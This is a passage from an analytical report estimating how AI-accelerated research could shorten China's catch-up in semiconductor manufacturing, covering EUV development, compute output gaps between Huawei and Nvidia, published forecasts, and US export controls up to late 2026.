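If f is 0.3, the ten years contain three years of physical work and seven of thinking. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the seven years to 0.7, so the job takes 3.7 years.

| Years to catch up | f = 0.3 | f = 0.6 |
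|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researchers | 10 | 10 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Thinking 100 times as fast | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Unlimited thinking speed | 3 | 6 |
| Thinking 10 times as fast, with half the physical work | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Raising the speed of thinking from 10 to 100 times saves less than eight months in either column. Halving the physical work saves 1.5 years in the first column and three in the second. Once thinking is fast, choosing better experiments saves much more time than thinking even faster. The last row overstates this saving, though, because it halves all the physical work, and choosing better experiments would not halve the time it takes to put up a building.

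The formula also assumes that thinking and physical work happen one after the other. In a real fab, engineers think about one batch while the next is in the machines. Speeding up thinking that already overlaps with a wait saves no time, so the formula overstates the gain for a well-run fab.

### How large the physical share is

Few estimates of this kind exist for any technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AI will become, but hardly at all about how long it would need to develop a particular technology. The only public example the essay gives is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. Epoch AI recommends defining one technology, stating what the AI can do, and then estimating the time. Chip-making suits that method, but the share of time spent on physical work has to be estimated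 from indirect evidence.

The trial times in the previous section are a starting point. A complete wafer run takes about 17 weeks, and a short trial covering a tenth of the process takes 1.7. With the same illustrative four weeks of thinking per trial, the physical share depends on the mix:

| Trials the team runs | Physical share of the time |
|---|---|
| Complete runs only | 81% |
| Two short trials for each complete run | 63% |
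| Four short trials for each complete run | 54% |
| Short trials only | 30% |

So a team at 0.3 almost never needs a complete run, while a team at 0.6 needs them regularly. The results depend heavily on the four weeks of thinking per trial. If each trial took eight weeks of thinking instead, the second row would fall to 46% and the last to 18%.

Past cases support both higher and lower estimates. Samsung built its first memory fab in six months when two to three years was normal, so some physical work can be done much faster than usual. But ASML spent years on EUV machines that broke down every few hours, and more thinking would not have let it expose many more wafers on them. Some of ASML's delay came from funding, since its customers didn't agree to fund the research until 2012. Better researchers could avoid that kind of delay only if funders believed them.

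Expert opinion seems to favour a low f. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University asked seven semiconductor experts what held China back most in chipmaking equipment. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, they ranked talent with technical know-how first, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and access to chipmaking machines to examine combined. But the panel was small, and part of "know-how" is experience, which superior intelligence would not supply.

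### Three gaps

A follower that already owns the right machines has a much smaller task than one that has to build them. The next table splits each task into thinking, physical trials and other physical work. The splits are judgements, but the cases give some support for the baselines.

| Years | New node, tools in hand | New node without EUV | Whole domestic tool industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 | 4 | 6 |
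| Physical trials | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Construction, deliveries and new suppliers | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total with ordinary researchers** | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Physical share, f | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Thinking 10 times as fast** | 2.3 | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| **The same, with half the trials** | 1.3 | 2.9 | 6.6 |

Intel took about five years to get from 14nm to 10nm, and Rapidus expects to take about as long to go from its founding to simple 2nm chips. The two years of trials leave time for six complete wafer runs in sequence, the top of the range in the previous section.

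Superior researchers would make the largest proportional difference here, cutting the time by between half and three quarters. If the node were the leader's newest, the follower would reach it 2.3 years after the leader instead of five. To close the remaining gap, the follower would then have to bring out new nodes faster than the leader, or work on two at once as Japanese memory makers did.

The middle column describes SMIC's position. SMIC shipped its first 7nm-class chips in 2022 and was still short of 5nm density in late 2025, so the eight-year figure depends on it reaching that density around 2030. The physical share is higher because multiple patterning makes each wafer take longer to process, and the follower needs more etching and deposition machines. Good researchers could reduce the defects that the extra steps cause, but the follower's large AI chips would probably still cost more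 than those of a rival with EUV.

Building a whole tool industry takes longest. Georgetown's CSET describes EUV as a 30-year race that ASML won. China is not starting from nothing, so 15 years is a fairer baseline, and two forecasts discussed below support it. Superior researchers would save the most time here, between 5.4 and 8.4 years, but the remaining wait would also be the longest.

One reason is the number of parts. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. If 20 critical components each had a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 20 were ready would be only 12%. Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV photoresist, for example, according to the AI Futures Project. China may be able to develop the parts side by side, or it may get stuck on one after another, in which case the nine physical years in the table are too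 few.

Researchers might also find a different way to make the light. A group at Tsinghua University is working on a source based on a particle accelerator, but it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and remains an academic project, according to Tom's Hardware. In the United States, xLight is developing an accelerator source that would feed light into ASML's scanners. Both would still need very good mirrors, which are the Shenzhen prototype's biggest problem. A company called Substrate wants to replace the whole system with X-ray lithography, but that is more speculative.

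The estimates in the table are fairly sensitive to f, the physical share. If thinking is ten times as fast, each increase of 0.1 in f adds about five months to the first task and 16 months to the third.

### Published forecasts

No published forecast gives a number for how much AI would shorten China's catch-up in chips, but several give dates for the catch-up, which can serve as baselines.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published a lithography forecast in June 2026 that uses ASML's history in two ways. The first method takes the time the industry needed to go from starting work on a technology to using it commercially, and adds that to the year China started. For EUV, this gives 2038 to 2044, depending on whether China's effort began in 2015 or 2021. The second method matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to advance from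 there, which gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV. They expect China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, but think it is unlikely to produce EUV machines within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). They place China roughly where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's first method.

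The earliest date comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. In 2025, the median answer from 27 forecasters to its question *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically* (2023) was November 2027.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A Chinese EUV machine | November 2027 (median) |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines, and EUV machines not yet in commercial use | By 2030 |
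| UBS, reported by TrendForce | Immersion scanners in high-volume production | 2028–2031 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese immersion scanners in large-scale use for 7nm chips | 2032–2038 |
| UBS, reported by TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Chinese EUV machines in large-scale use for 5nm chips | 2037–2044 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. The AI Futures Project points out that one working prototype might settle the Metaculus question, years before a fab could use such a machine for production. Patel's EUV milestone is also easy to meet early, since ASML's machines could have counted as pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. For DUV, UBS estimates when the machines will be produced, while the AI Futures Project estimates when fabs will be using them to make 7nm chips in quantity. Their evidence also differs, with UBS pointing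 to a surge in Chinese patents, especially on light sources, and the AI Futures Project extrapolating from the slow progress of a single company.

*Why America Wins*, an earlier essay also from the AI Futures Project, varies how strictly the United States enforces its export controls. It forecasts that China will make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays as loose as before, and in the late 2030s if enforcement becomes strict and also covers equipment and components. The difference of about five years is close to what thinking ten times as fast would save in developing the domestic tool industry.

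If superior researchers started at the end of 2026, the 15-year task would finish around 2036, or around 2033 if they also halved the trials. The 2036 date is close to the earliest that UBS considers likely. Finishing by 2030 would mean doing 15 years' work in about four. With thinking ten times as fast and no saving on trials, that is possible only if f is below about 0.19, which means less than three of the 15 years are physical work. Anyone who expects commercial Chinese EUV by 2030 has to believe that the share of physical work is roughly that small, or that AI would remove most of the trials.

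#### The speed-ups in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario has Chinese chips about three years behind the frontier in mid-2026, near the low end of what analysts have measured. Its much larger speed-ups apply to AI research. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each step would take if humans did all the software work, then divides by a speed-up from AI. The method resembles the one used here but leaves out hardware.

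*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the speed-ups the forecast assumes. They rise from 5-fold for an AI that codes better than any person, to 25-fold for a superhuman AI researcher, and eventually to 2,000-fold. Under the formula, a 25-fold speed-up requires physical waits to take up no more than 4% of the time, and a 2,000-fold speed-up requires them to take up no more than 0.05%.

Such small shares are more plausible for software, where many experiments finish in hours. Even there, *Why America Wins* describes a model in which multiplying research talent by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold, because researchers run short of computing power for their experiments. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.47 in the ideas production function from the previous section. A 25-fold speed-up would cut the 15-year task to about seven months, roughly the time it takes to assemble and install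 a single EUV machine.

#### Could the physical times shrink too?

The formula treats the physical work as fixed unless better researchers need fewer trials. Davidson and colleagues think AI might also shorten the waits themselves, for example by inventing quicker ways to build fabs. They note that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. They expect fewer doublings from extra thinking alone, but still more than one. Leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they see about a 65% chance that AI research on chips could keep speeding up its own progress.

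If AI found ways to halve all the remaining physical times three years into the 15-year task, the total would drop from 9.6 years to about 6.5. But someone would first have to prove the faster methods in a fab, which takes physical trials too. If the leader could also use these methods, they would help a follower less than the total suggests.

The AI Futures Project lists similar possibilities, including automated laboratories that run experiments faster and AI researchers that learn more from each experiment. Coding agents could already help, since an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code. The group leaves these effects out of its dates and calls them "a large source of uncertainty".

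### What would move the estimate most

The most useful number would be how many complete wafer runs a fab with the best AI systems needs to bring a new node to a good yield. If the fab already has the machines and thinking is ten times as fast, the job takes 2.3 years with six runs and just under one year with two. Chipmakers rarely publish such counts, but outsiders can see how long a node takes to reach good yields. If a chipmaker did this in a few months, instead of the usual one to two years, on two consecutive nodes that were new to it, the physical share would have to be well below the range used here.

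For the tool industry, the AI Futures Project recommends watching whether Chinese fabs run real wafers on Chinese scanners and giving much less weight to announcements. Fabs have been reluctant so far. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a Chinese-made scanner in its fab. ASML's machines give better yields and process more wafers, so a fab that can still use them has little reason to risk a Chinese one. The trials account for six of the 15 years in the table, and most trials can't begin until a fab accepts the machines.

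## How long a lead in computing power lasts

The estimates in the previous section assume the leader's chips stay the same, but in practice the leader keeps improving them while the follower catches up. Premise 4, that the leader does not pull away, looks false so far for AI chips in 2026, because the leader is expanding quickly and also has the stronger AI.

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Part of that growth comes from better chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, or about 1.6-fold a year. The rest, roughly 1.5-fold a year, comes from making more chips. A follower whose chips did not improve would have to make 2.5 times as many chips each year as the year before to keep its share of the world's output.

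### Output and stock

Yearly output and installed stock can move at different speeds, so they need separate calculations. If both sides' outputs grow steadily, a short formula gives the time until the follower's output equals the leader's:

years to equal output = ln(leader's output / follower's output) / ln(follower's growth factor / leader's growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a growth factor is the number by which output multiplies each year. If the follower starts at 5.3% of the leader's output, McGuire's high case for Huawei in 2025, and its output doubles relative to the leader's every year, the formula gives 2.94 / 0.69, or about 4.2 years.

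Doubling output relative to the leader every year is hard because the leader is growing too. If the leader's output grows 2.5-fold a year, the follower's has to grow fivefold, and after 4.2 years the follower would be making more than 900 times as much computing power a year as when it started.

Matching the leader's stock takes longer, because the leader has been accumulating chips for years. The table assumes that the leader's stock starts at 1.5 times its yearly output. The ratio comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old. The table also assumes that the follower starts with 5.3% of the leader's stock and that no chips wear out.

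| Leader's output | Follower's output | Years to equal output | Years to equal stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows 5-fold a year | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows 3.75-fold a year | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Stays constant | Doubles every year | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | Grows 2.5-fold a year | Never | Never |

After a leader loses its lead in chip output, its older chips keep it ahead in total computing power for about two and a half years if its output has stopped growing. If its output is growing fast, they keep it ahead for only about ten months, because most of its chips are new.

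A follower can also gain computing power without making the chips itself. ChinaTalk estimated that China can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total. About 900,000 of that comes from Chinese companies' own chips, 460,000 from legal imports, 450,000 from smuggling and 1 million from renting abroad. The smuggling and rental figures are very uncertain, and the 90% range for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. On these estimates, only a third of China's computing power comes from Chinese chip companies, so its position depends more on imports, smuggling and renting than on SMIC.

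Smuggling also greatly affects how much computing power China adds each year. Astral Codex Ten cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and 10 times as much if it continued at the usual rate.

### Whether Huawei's output is catching up

Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce a 200th of Nvidia's output in 2026 and a 100th in 2028. Under the formula, that is a relative gain of 1.4-fold a year, and at that pace Huawei would match Nvidia around 2041.

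Epoch AI also considers a more optimistic case, in which Chinese factories process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and put 30% of them into high-bandwidth memory. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about 1 million in 2028. That would be only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's output if Nvidia kept growing at the pace Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 to 2028. If both companies kept growing at those rates, Huawei would catch up between about 2034 and 2037. These dates are generous to Huawei, since few industries keep growing about fourfold a year for so long.

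Huawei looks less far behind when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data reaches the processor, than by arithmetic. By bandwidth, and again with only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to rise from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, a rate that would bring parity around 2036. Bandwidth is often the better measure for running finished AI models. But Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The leader's newest chips are therefore improving faster at running agents than at arithmetic.

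Besides Nvidia, American suppliers include Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips with Google. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips, more than twice what Huawei is expected to make in the whole year. Other Chinese firms also make AI chips, but fewer than Huawei.

### Who has the better AI

Superior intelligence could change these growth rates, widening or narrowing the gap depending on who has it. Suppose a gap equals five years of the leader's ordinary progress, AI makes thinking ten times as fast, and half of the work of improving chips is physical. By the formula in the previous section, whoever has the AI would then improve chips about 1.8 times as fast.

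The table applies this to two followers, one that already makes two years' worth of progress each calendar year and one that only keeps pace, as SMIC has roughly done with TSMC.

| Who has the better AI | Follower that moves twice as fast as the leader | Follower that keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Gap closes in 5 years | Gap stays at 5 years |
| The leader only | Closes in more than 25 years | Widens by 0.8 years every year |
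| The follower only | Closes in 1.9 years | Closes in 6.1 years |
| Both | Closes in 2.8 years | Stays at 5 years |
| The leader, then the follower seven months later | Closes in 3.3 years | Widens to 5.5 years, then stays there |

Late 2026 is closest to the last row. On Epoch AI's combined index of AI ability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

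Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so they probably favor its model. A few percentage points can also represent months of work when the best models are close to the top of a test. Seven months seems the fairest single figure, but it is based on released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

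#### The hardware leader has the better AI

If the leader kept its best AI to itself, the gap would widen, and a follower that had been gaining would almost stop catching up. More chips also let the leader run more copies of its AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that a country with ten times the computing power can employ ten times as many. Some of these AI systems could work on developing better chips.

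However, the United States relies heavily on foreign companies such as TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix for its hardware. American AI speeds up the leading side's chip-making only if these companies use it on their own production data, which they guard closely.

#### The follower has the better AI

People usually have this case in mind when they say that superior intelligence closes a hardware gap. In the table, superior intelligence closes a five-year gap in about two years if the follower was already gaining, and in about six years if the follower was only keeping pace. Nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests that China is about to be in this position.

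A follower with a better model would have fewer chips to run it on. If it had a tenth of the leader's chips and its AI did twice as much research per chip, it would do a fifth of the leader's research. This shortage matters less for chip-making than for the whole economy, because one chipmaker's process research probably needs only a small part of a country's AI chips. RAND makes a similar point about training models, that a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make many or sell them widely.

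#### Both have it

When both sides have equally good AI, a follower that was already gaining catches up sooner because both sides progress faster. A follower that was only keeping pace stays behind by what used to be five years of progress. The leader now makes that much progress in 2.8 years, so the follower's chips are fewer years out of date, but the performance gap is the same.

The follower may gain more than the leader from the same AI, because repeating proven steps takes fewer trial wafers. If thinking made up 60% of the follower's work and 40% of the leader's, a follower that had been keeping pace would instead close the gap in about eight years.

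#### The better model spreads

A model can spread because its maker publishes it, because someone steals it, or because foreigners pay to use it. Publication alone spreads ability quickly. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances in training methods soon reach the other country, openly or by theft.

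According to the table, getting the AI seven months late sets the follower back only about half a year in the hardware race. The delay matters much more if AI itself starts to improve faster. At five times today's pace, AI would make almost three years of present-day progress in seven months.

A stolen or published model still needs chips to run on. Once both sides have the same model, the main difference left between them is the hardware gap, which lets the leader run many more copies.

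### Ways round the gap

A follower that cannot make the best chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. Huawei is trying several methods, each with a drawback that the leader does not face.

#### Linking more chips together

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Huawei chips across 16 racks with fast links, while Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei plans clusters of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and 15,488 by late 2027, according to Epoch AI. On paper, 8,192 of Huawei's newest chips can do as much 4-bit arithmetic as about 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks.

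The CloudMatrix reaches about 300 petaflops but uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, it does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as a 72-chip rack of Nvidia's B200s, so each calculation takes more than twice as much electricity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and that its computers use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The largest American site has about 14 times as much computing power. To match it with the same chips, Huawei would need roughly 2.4 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. China could probably supply that, since it builds power stations quickly, but it would also need 14 times as many chips.

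Moving data is also difficult in a large cluster. Inside one Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so it connects them in tiers, and data crossing the cluster goes through shared links that can become congested. The arrangement suits models that split their work among many specialised parts, called experts, because the messages between chips are small. For other jobs, programmers must keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

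Programmers using Huawei's chips also have to work with software that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Chinese AI companies could help Huawei improve it by reporting faults as they use the chips more.

Linking chips lets them work together on bigger jobs but doesn't add to total computing power. Huawei can use 8,192 chips to train one large model, but it can't use them for anything else at the same time.

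#### Bigger packages and stacked chips

Huawei plans to make its AI chips about four times as fast between 2026 and 2028. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. A faulty part or a bad connection can then ruin a larger and more expensive product. China starts from a fairly strong position in packaging, because firms such as JCET have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers in its products.

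The leader can use the same method. TSMC plans to increase its package size from 5.5 reticles in 2026 to 14 in 2028, which would give Nvidia room for about 2.5 times as much silicon. A reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Huawei, which uses stacking in its 2026 phone chip, also hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4nm process by 2031 by stacking two layers of 5nm-class silicon. Epoch AI thinks such a chip would still trail a true 1.4nm one in power use, yield and cost. Stacking also traps more heat, which is a bigger problem for AI chips because they produce hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

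Nvidia is expected to stack its AI chips in 2028, two years before Huawei, and to start from denser silicon. Its chips would then have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for Huawei's, increasing its density advantage from about twofold to nearly fourfold. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 4-bit arithmetic in 2027, up from about 7 times in 2026.

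#### New materials

The Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei opened a pilot production line in July 2026 for chips made from two-dimensional materials, which are films one or a few atoms thick. A company executive expects it to make chips equivalent to 5nm by 2029 without EUV lithography (Jiang 2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*).

The date comes from the company, and a pilot line is an early stage. The line uses 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 12-inch wafers in modern fabs. Yuanjiwei would also start at the beginning of the learning curve, with no rival's production to learn from. If the method worked, it would be very valuable to China because it would remove the need for the machine that China finds hardest to build.

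CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts pay too little attention to routes like this one, and notes that China became a leader in electric cars without first mastering petrol engines. It also recalls that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s, when many people expected printing with ordinary light to reach its limit. Engineers kept improving optical machines, and X-ray lithography never replaced them. The example shows that experts can misjudge the future of lithography, and that companies can lose large investments by betting on an unconventional method.

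#### More efficient algorithms

A better training method can save as much computing power as a new chip, and researchers don't need a fab to find one. CSIS suggests that China has a strong reason to look for methods that need less hardware. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are so far no more efficient than American ones, and that most claims to the contrary come from miscounting chips.

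A more efficient method that both sides know leaves the ratio of their effective computing power unchanged, but it lets the follower reach a given ability sooner. For example, if the computing power needed for some task fell by two-thirds each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could do the task 2.1 years after the leader, even if it added no chips. To get ahead through better methods, the follower would need to find a very large improvement and keep it secret.

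### AI forecasts and chip dates

How much these delays matter depends on when very capable AI arrives. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters behind the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow it down. The expected dates for Chinese chips are later than that.

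| Date | What forecasters or companies expect |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers |
| 2028 | The Chinese government's target for working chips from its EUV prototype |
| 2029 | Yuanjiwei's 5nm-equivalent chips without EUV |
| 2030 | A more realistic date for the EUV prototype's first chips, and Huawei's first stacked AI chip |
| 2034–2041 | Huawei's output equals Nvidia's, on the extrapolations above |
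| 2036 or later | Chinese EUV machines in commercial use, according to UBS and the AI Futures Project |

#### If AI comes first

On these dates, powerful AI would arrive while the leader still had most of the world's AI chips. A new chip factory takes about two years to build, so the chips available in 2027 and 2028 will come mostly from factories that already exist or are under construction. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the number that can run depends on chips, the United States could pull further ahead when progress was fastest.

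Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as accepting a lag of one to two years in AI and trying to win by putting AI to work in factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does. This is reasonable if AI improves steadily, but it looks much worse if American AI becomes far better than any human while Chinese AI is still a year or two behind. RAND objects to the strategy even without such a jump, because putting AI to work across an economy also takes a great many chips.

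CSIS argues against relying on national totals, because China needs enough chips in one place for one company to match the best American models. CSIS thought China could probably already match the 100,000-chip clusters that the largest American companies were then using. According to Epoch AI's records, the Horinger data centre is about as powerful as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, so it is a little over two years behind. Since then, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a level that the leaders passed by early 2025, so its lag would grow to about three years. China may have larger sites that outsiders have not found.

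#### If AI comes slowly

In a comment on the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to the AI 2027 scenario's forecast of computing power wrote that China had "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have mastered EUV lithography, and the United States might be short of electricity while China was not. If powerful AI took until 2040, the American lead in 2027 would matter little.

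CSIS and RAND both expect the follower's position to worsen over time in at least one respect, because the best models have needed more and more chips. CSIS expects a single model to need millions by 2030. China can gather 100,000 chips from imports, smuggling and its own factories, but would find it much harder to gather several million. Time therefore helps the follower only if its output grows faster than the leader's. So far, neither Huawei's total output nor its chips' performance has done so.

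If AI progresses slowly, the follower would also lack the superior intelligence that could shorten its work. By the previous section's estimate, that intelligence would let the follower complete a domestic tool industry between 2033 and 2036 instead of about 2041. Even with that help, the follower would spend at least six years competing against the same kind of AI running on far more chips.

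## What follows for export controls and compute governance

Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to keep China's chip industry behind by limiting what it can buy. How well such controls would work against superior intelligence depends on whether better researchers could replace what the controls block.

### The controls up to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the US export controls. Most of them require sellers to get a licence, which BIS can refuse. They also apply to foreign companies, because the United States claims authority over many products made abroad with American technology.

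| Date | Country | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
| 2019–2020 | United States | Puts Huawei and then SMIC on its trade blacklist |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and Americans' work at advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
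| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the better immersion scanners |
| October 2023 | United States | Covers many more chips and tools |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds older immersion scanners, including the NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more entities |
| September 2025 | United States | Extends the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms, then suspends the change in November |
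| January 2026 | United States | Starts to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | United States | Restricts chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The October 2022 rule created new legal categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). It applied to all of China, not just its military. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that China deliberately ties its commercial AI companies to its military, so a control aimed only at the military would not work.

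Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers slightly weaker chips, which BIS judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models, according to a think-tank report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). BIS took a year to close that gap in its controls.

Allies matter because American companies do not make every chip-making tool. The December 2024 update exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

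American policy has also loosened at times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration dropped it in May without enforcing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the blacklist's expansion to subsidiaries on hold until 10 January 2027.

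#### Rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this the path of least resistance around the controls. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill has not become law.

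The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, regulates remote access through the chips in the data centre. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule is not a complete ban, because BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media and will decide licence applications case by case.

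The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. To stay under it, Chinese firms would have to spread the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents they rent abroad over more than 1,300 data centres, none of them linked, because the rule counts linked sites together. A start-up that needs a few hundred chips can still rent them.

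The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company, and makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have foundries abroad make AI chips for them. In June, two senators had asked for tighter foundry rules because they were worried that TSMC might make such chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reported.

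Enforcement has been slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in mid-2025. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company, and President Trump suggested that officials may have held back to avoid harming relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

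#### The MATCH Act

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. China denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026). The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.

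The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools, or their companies would face penalties and limits on access to the US market. It would also restrict sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, which provides about 20% of ASML's revenue. JPMorgan estimates that the act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, as 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The Dutch government calls the act an unacceptable extension of American law to foreign companies.

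The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Days later Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027. The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

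### How much of each control would survive

Controls on things that take years to build should stay effective longer than controls on knowledge. The estimates of years saved allow a rough test of this, because the delay from tool controls is the difference between a follower's catch-up time without foreign tools and its catch-up time with them.

| Follower's researchers | New node, all tools available | Extra time without EUV | Extra time without any foreign tools |
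|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Thinking 10 times as fast | 2.3 years | 2.1 years | 7.3 years |
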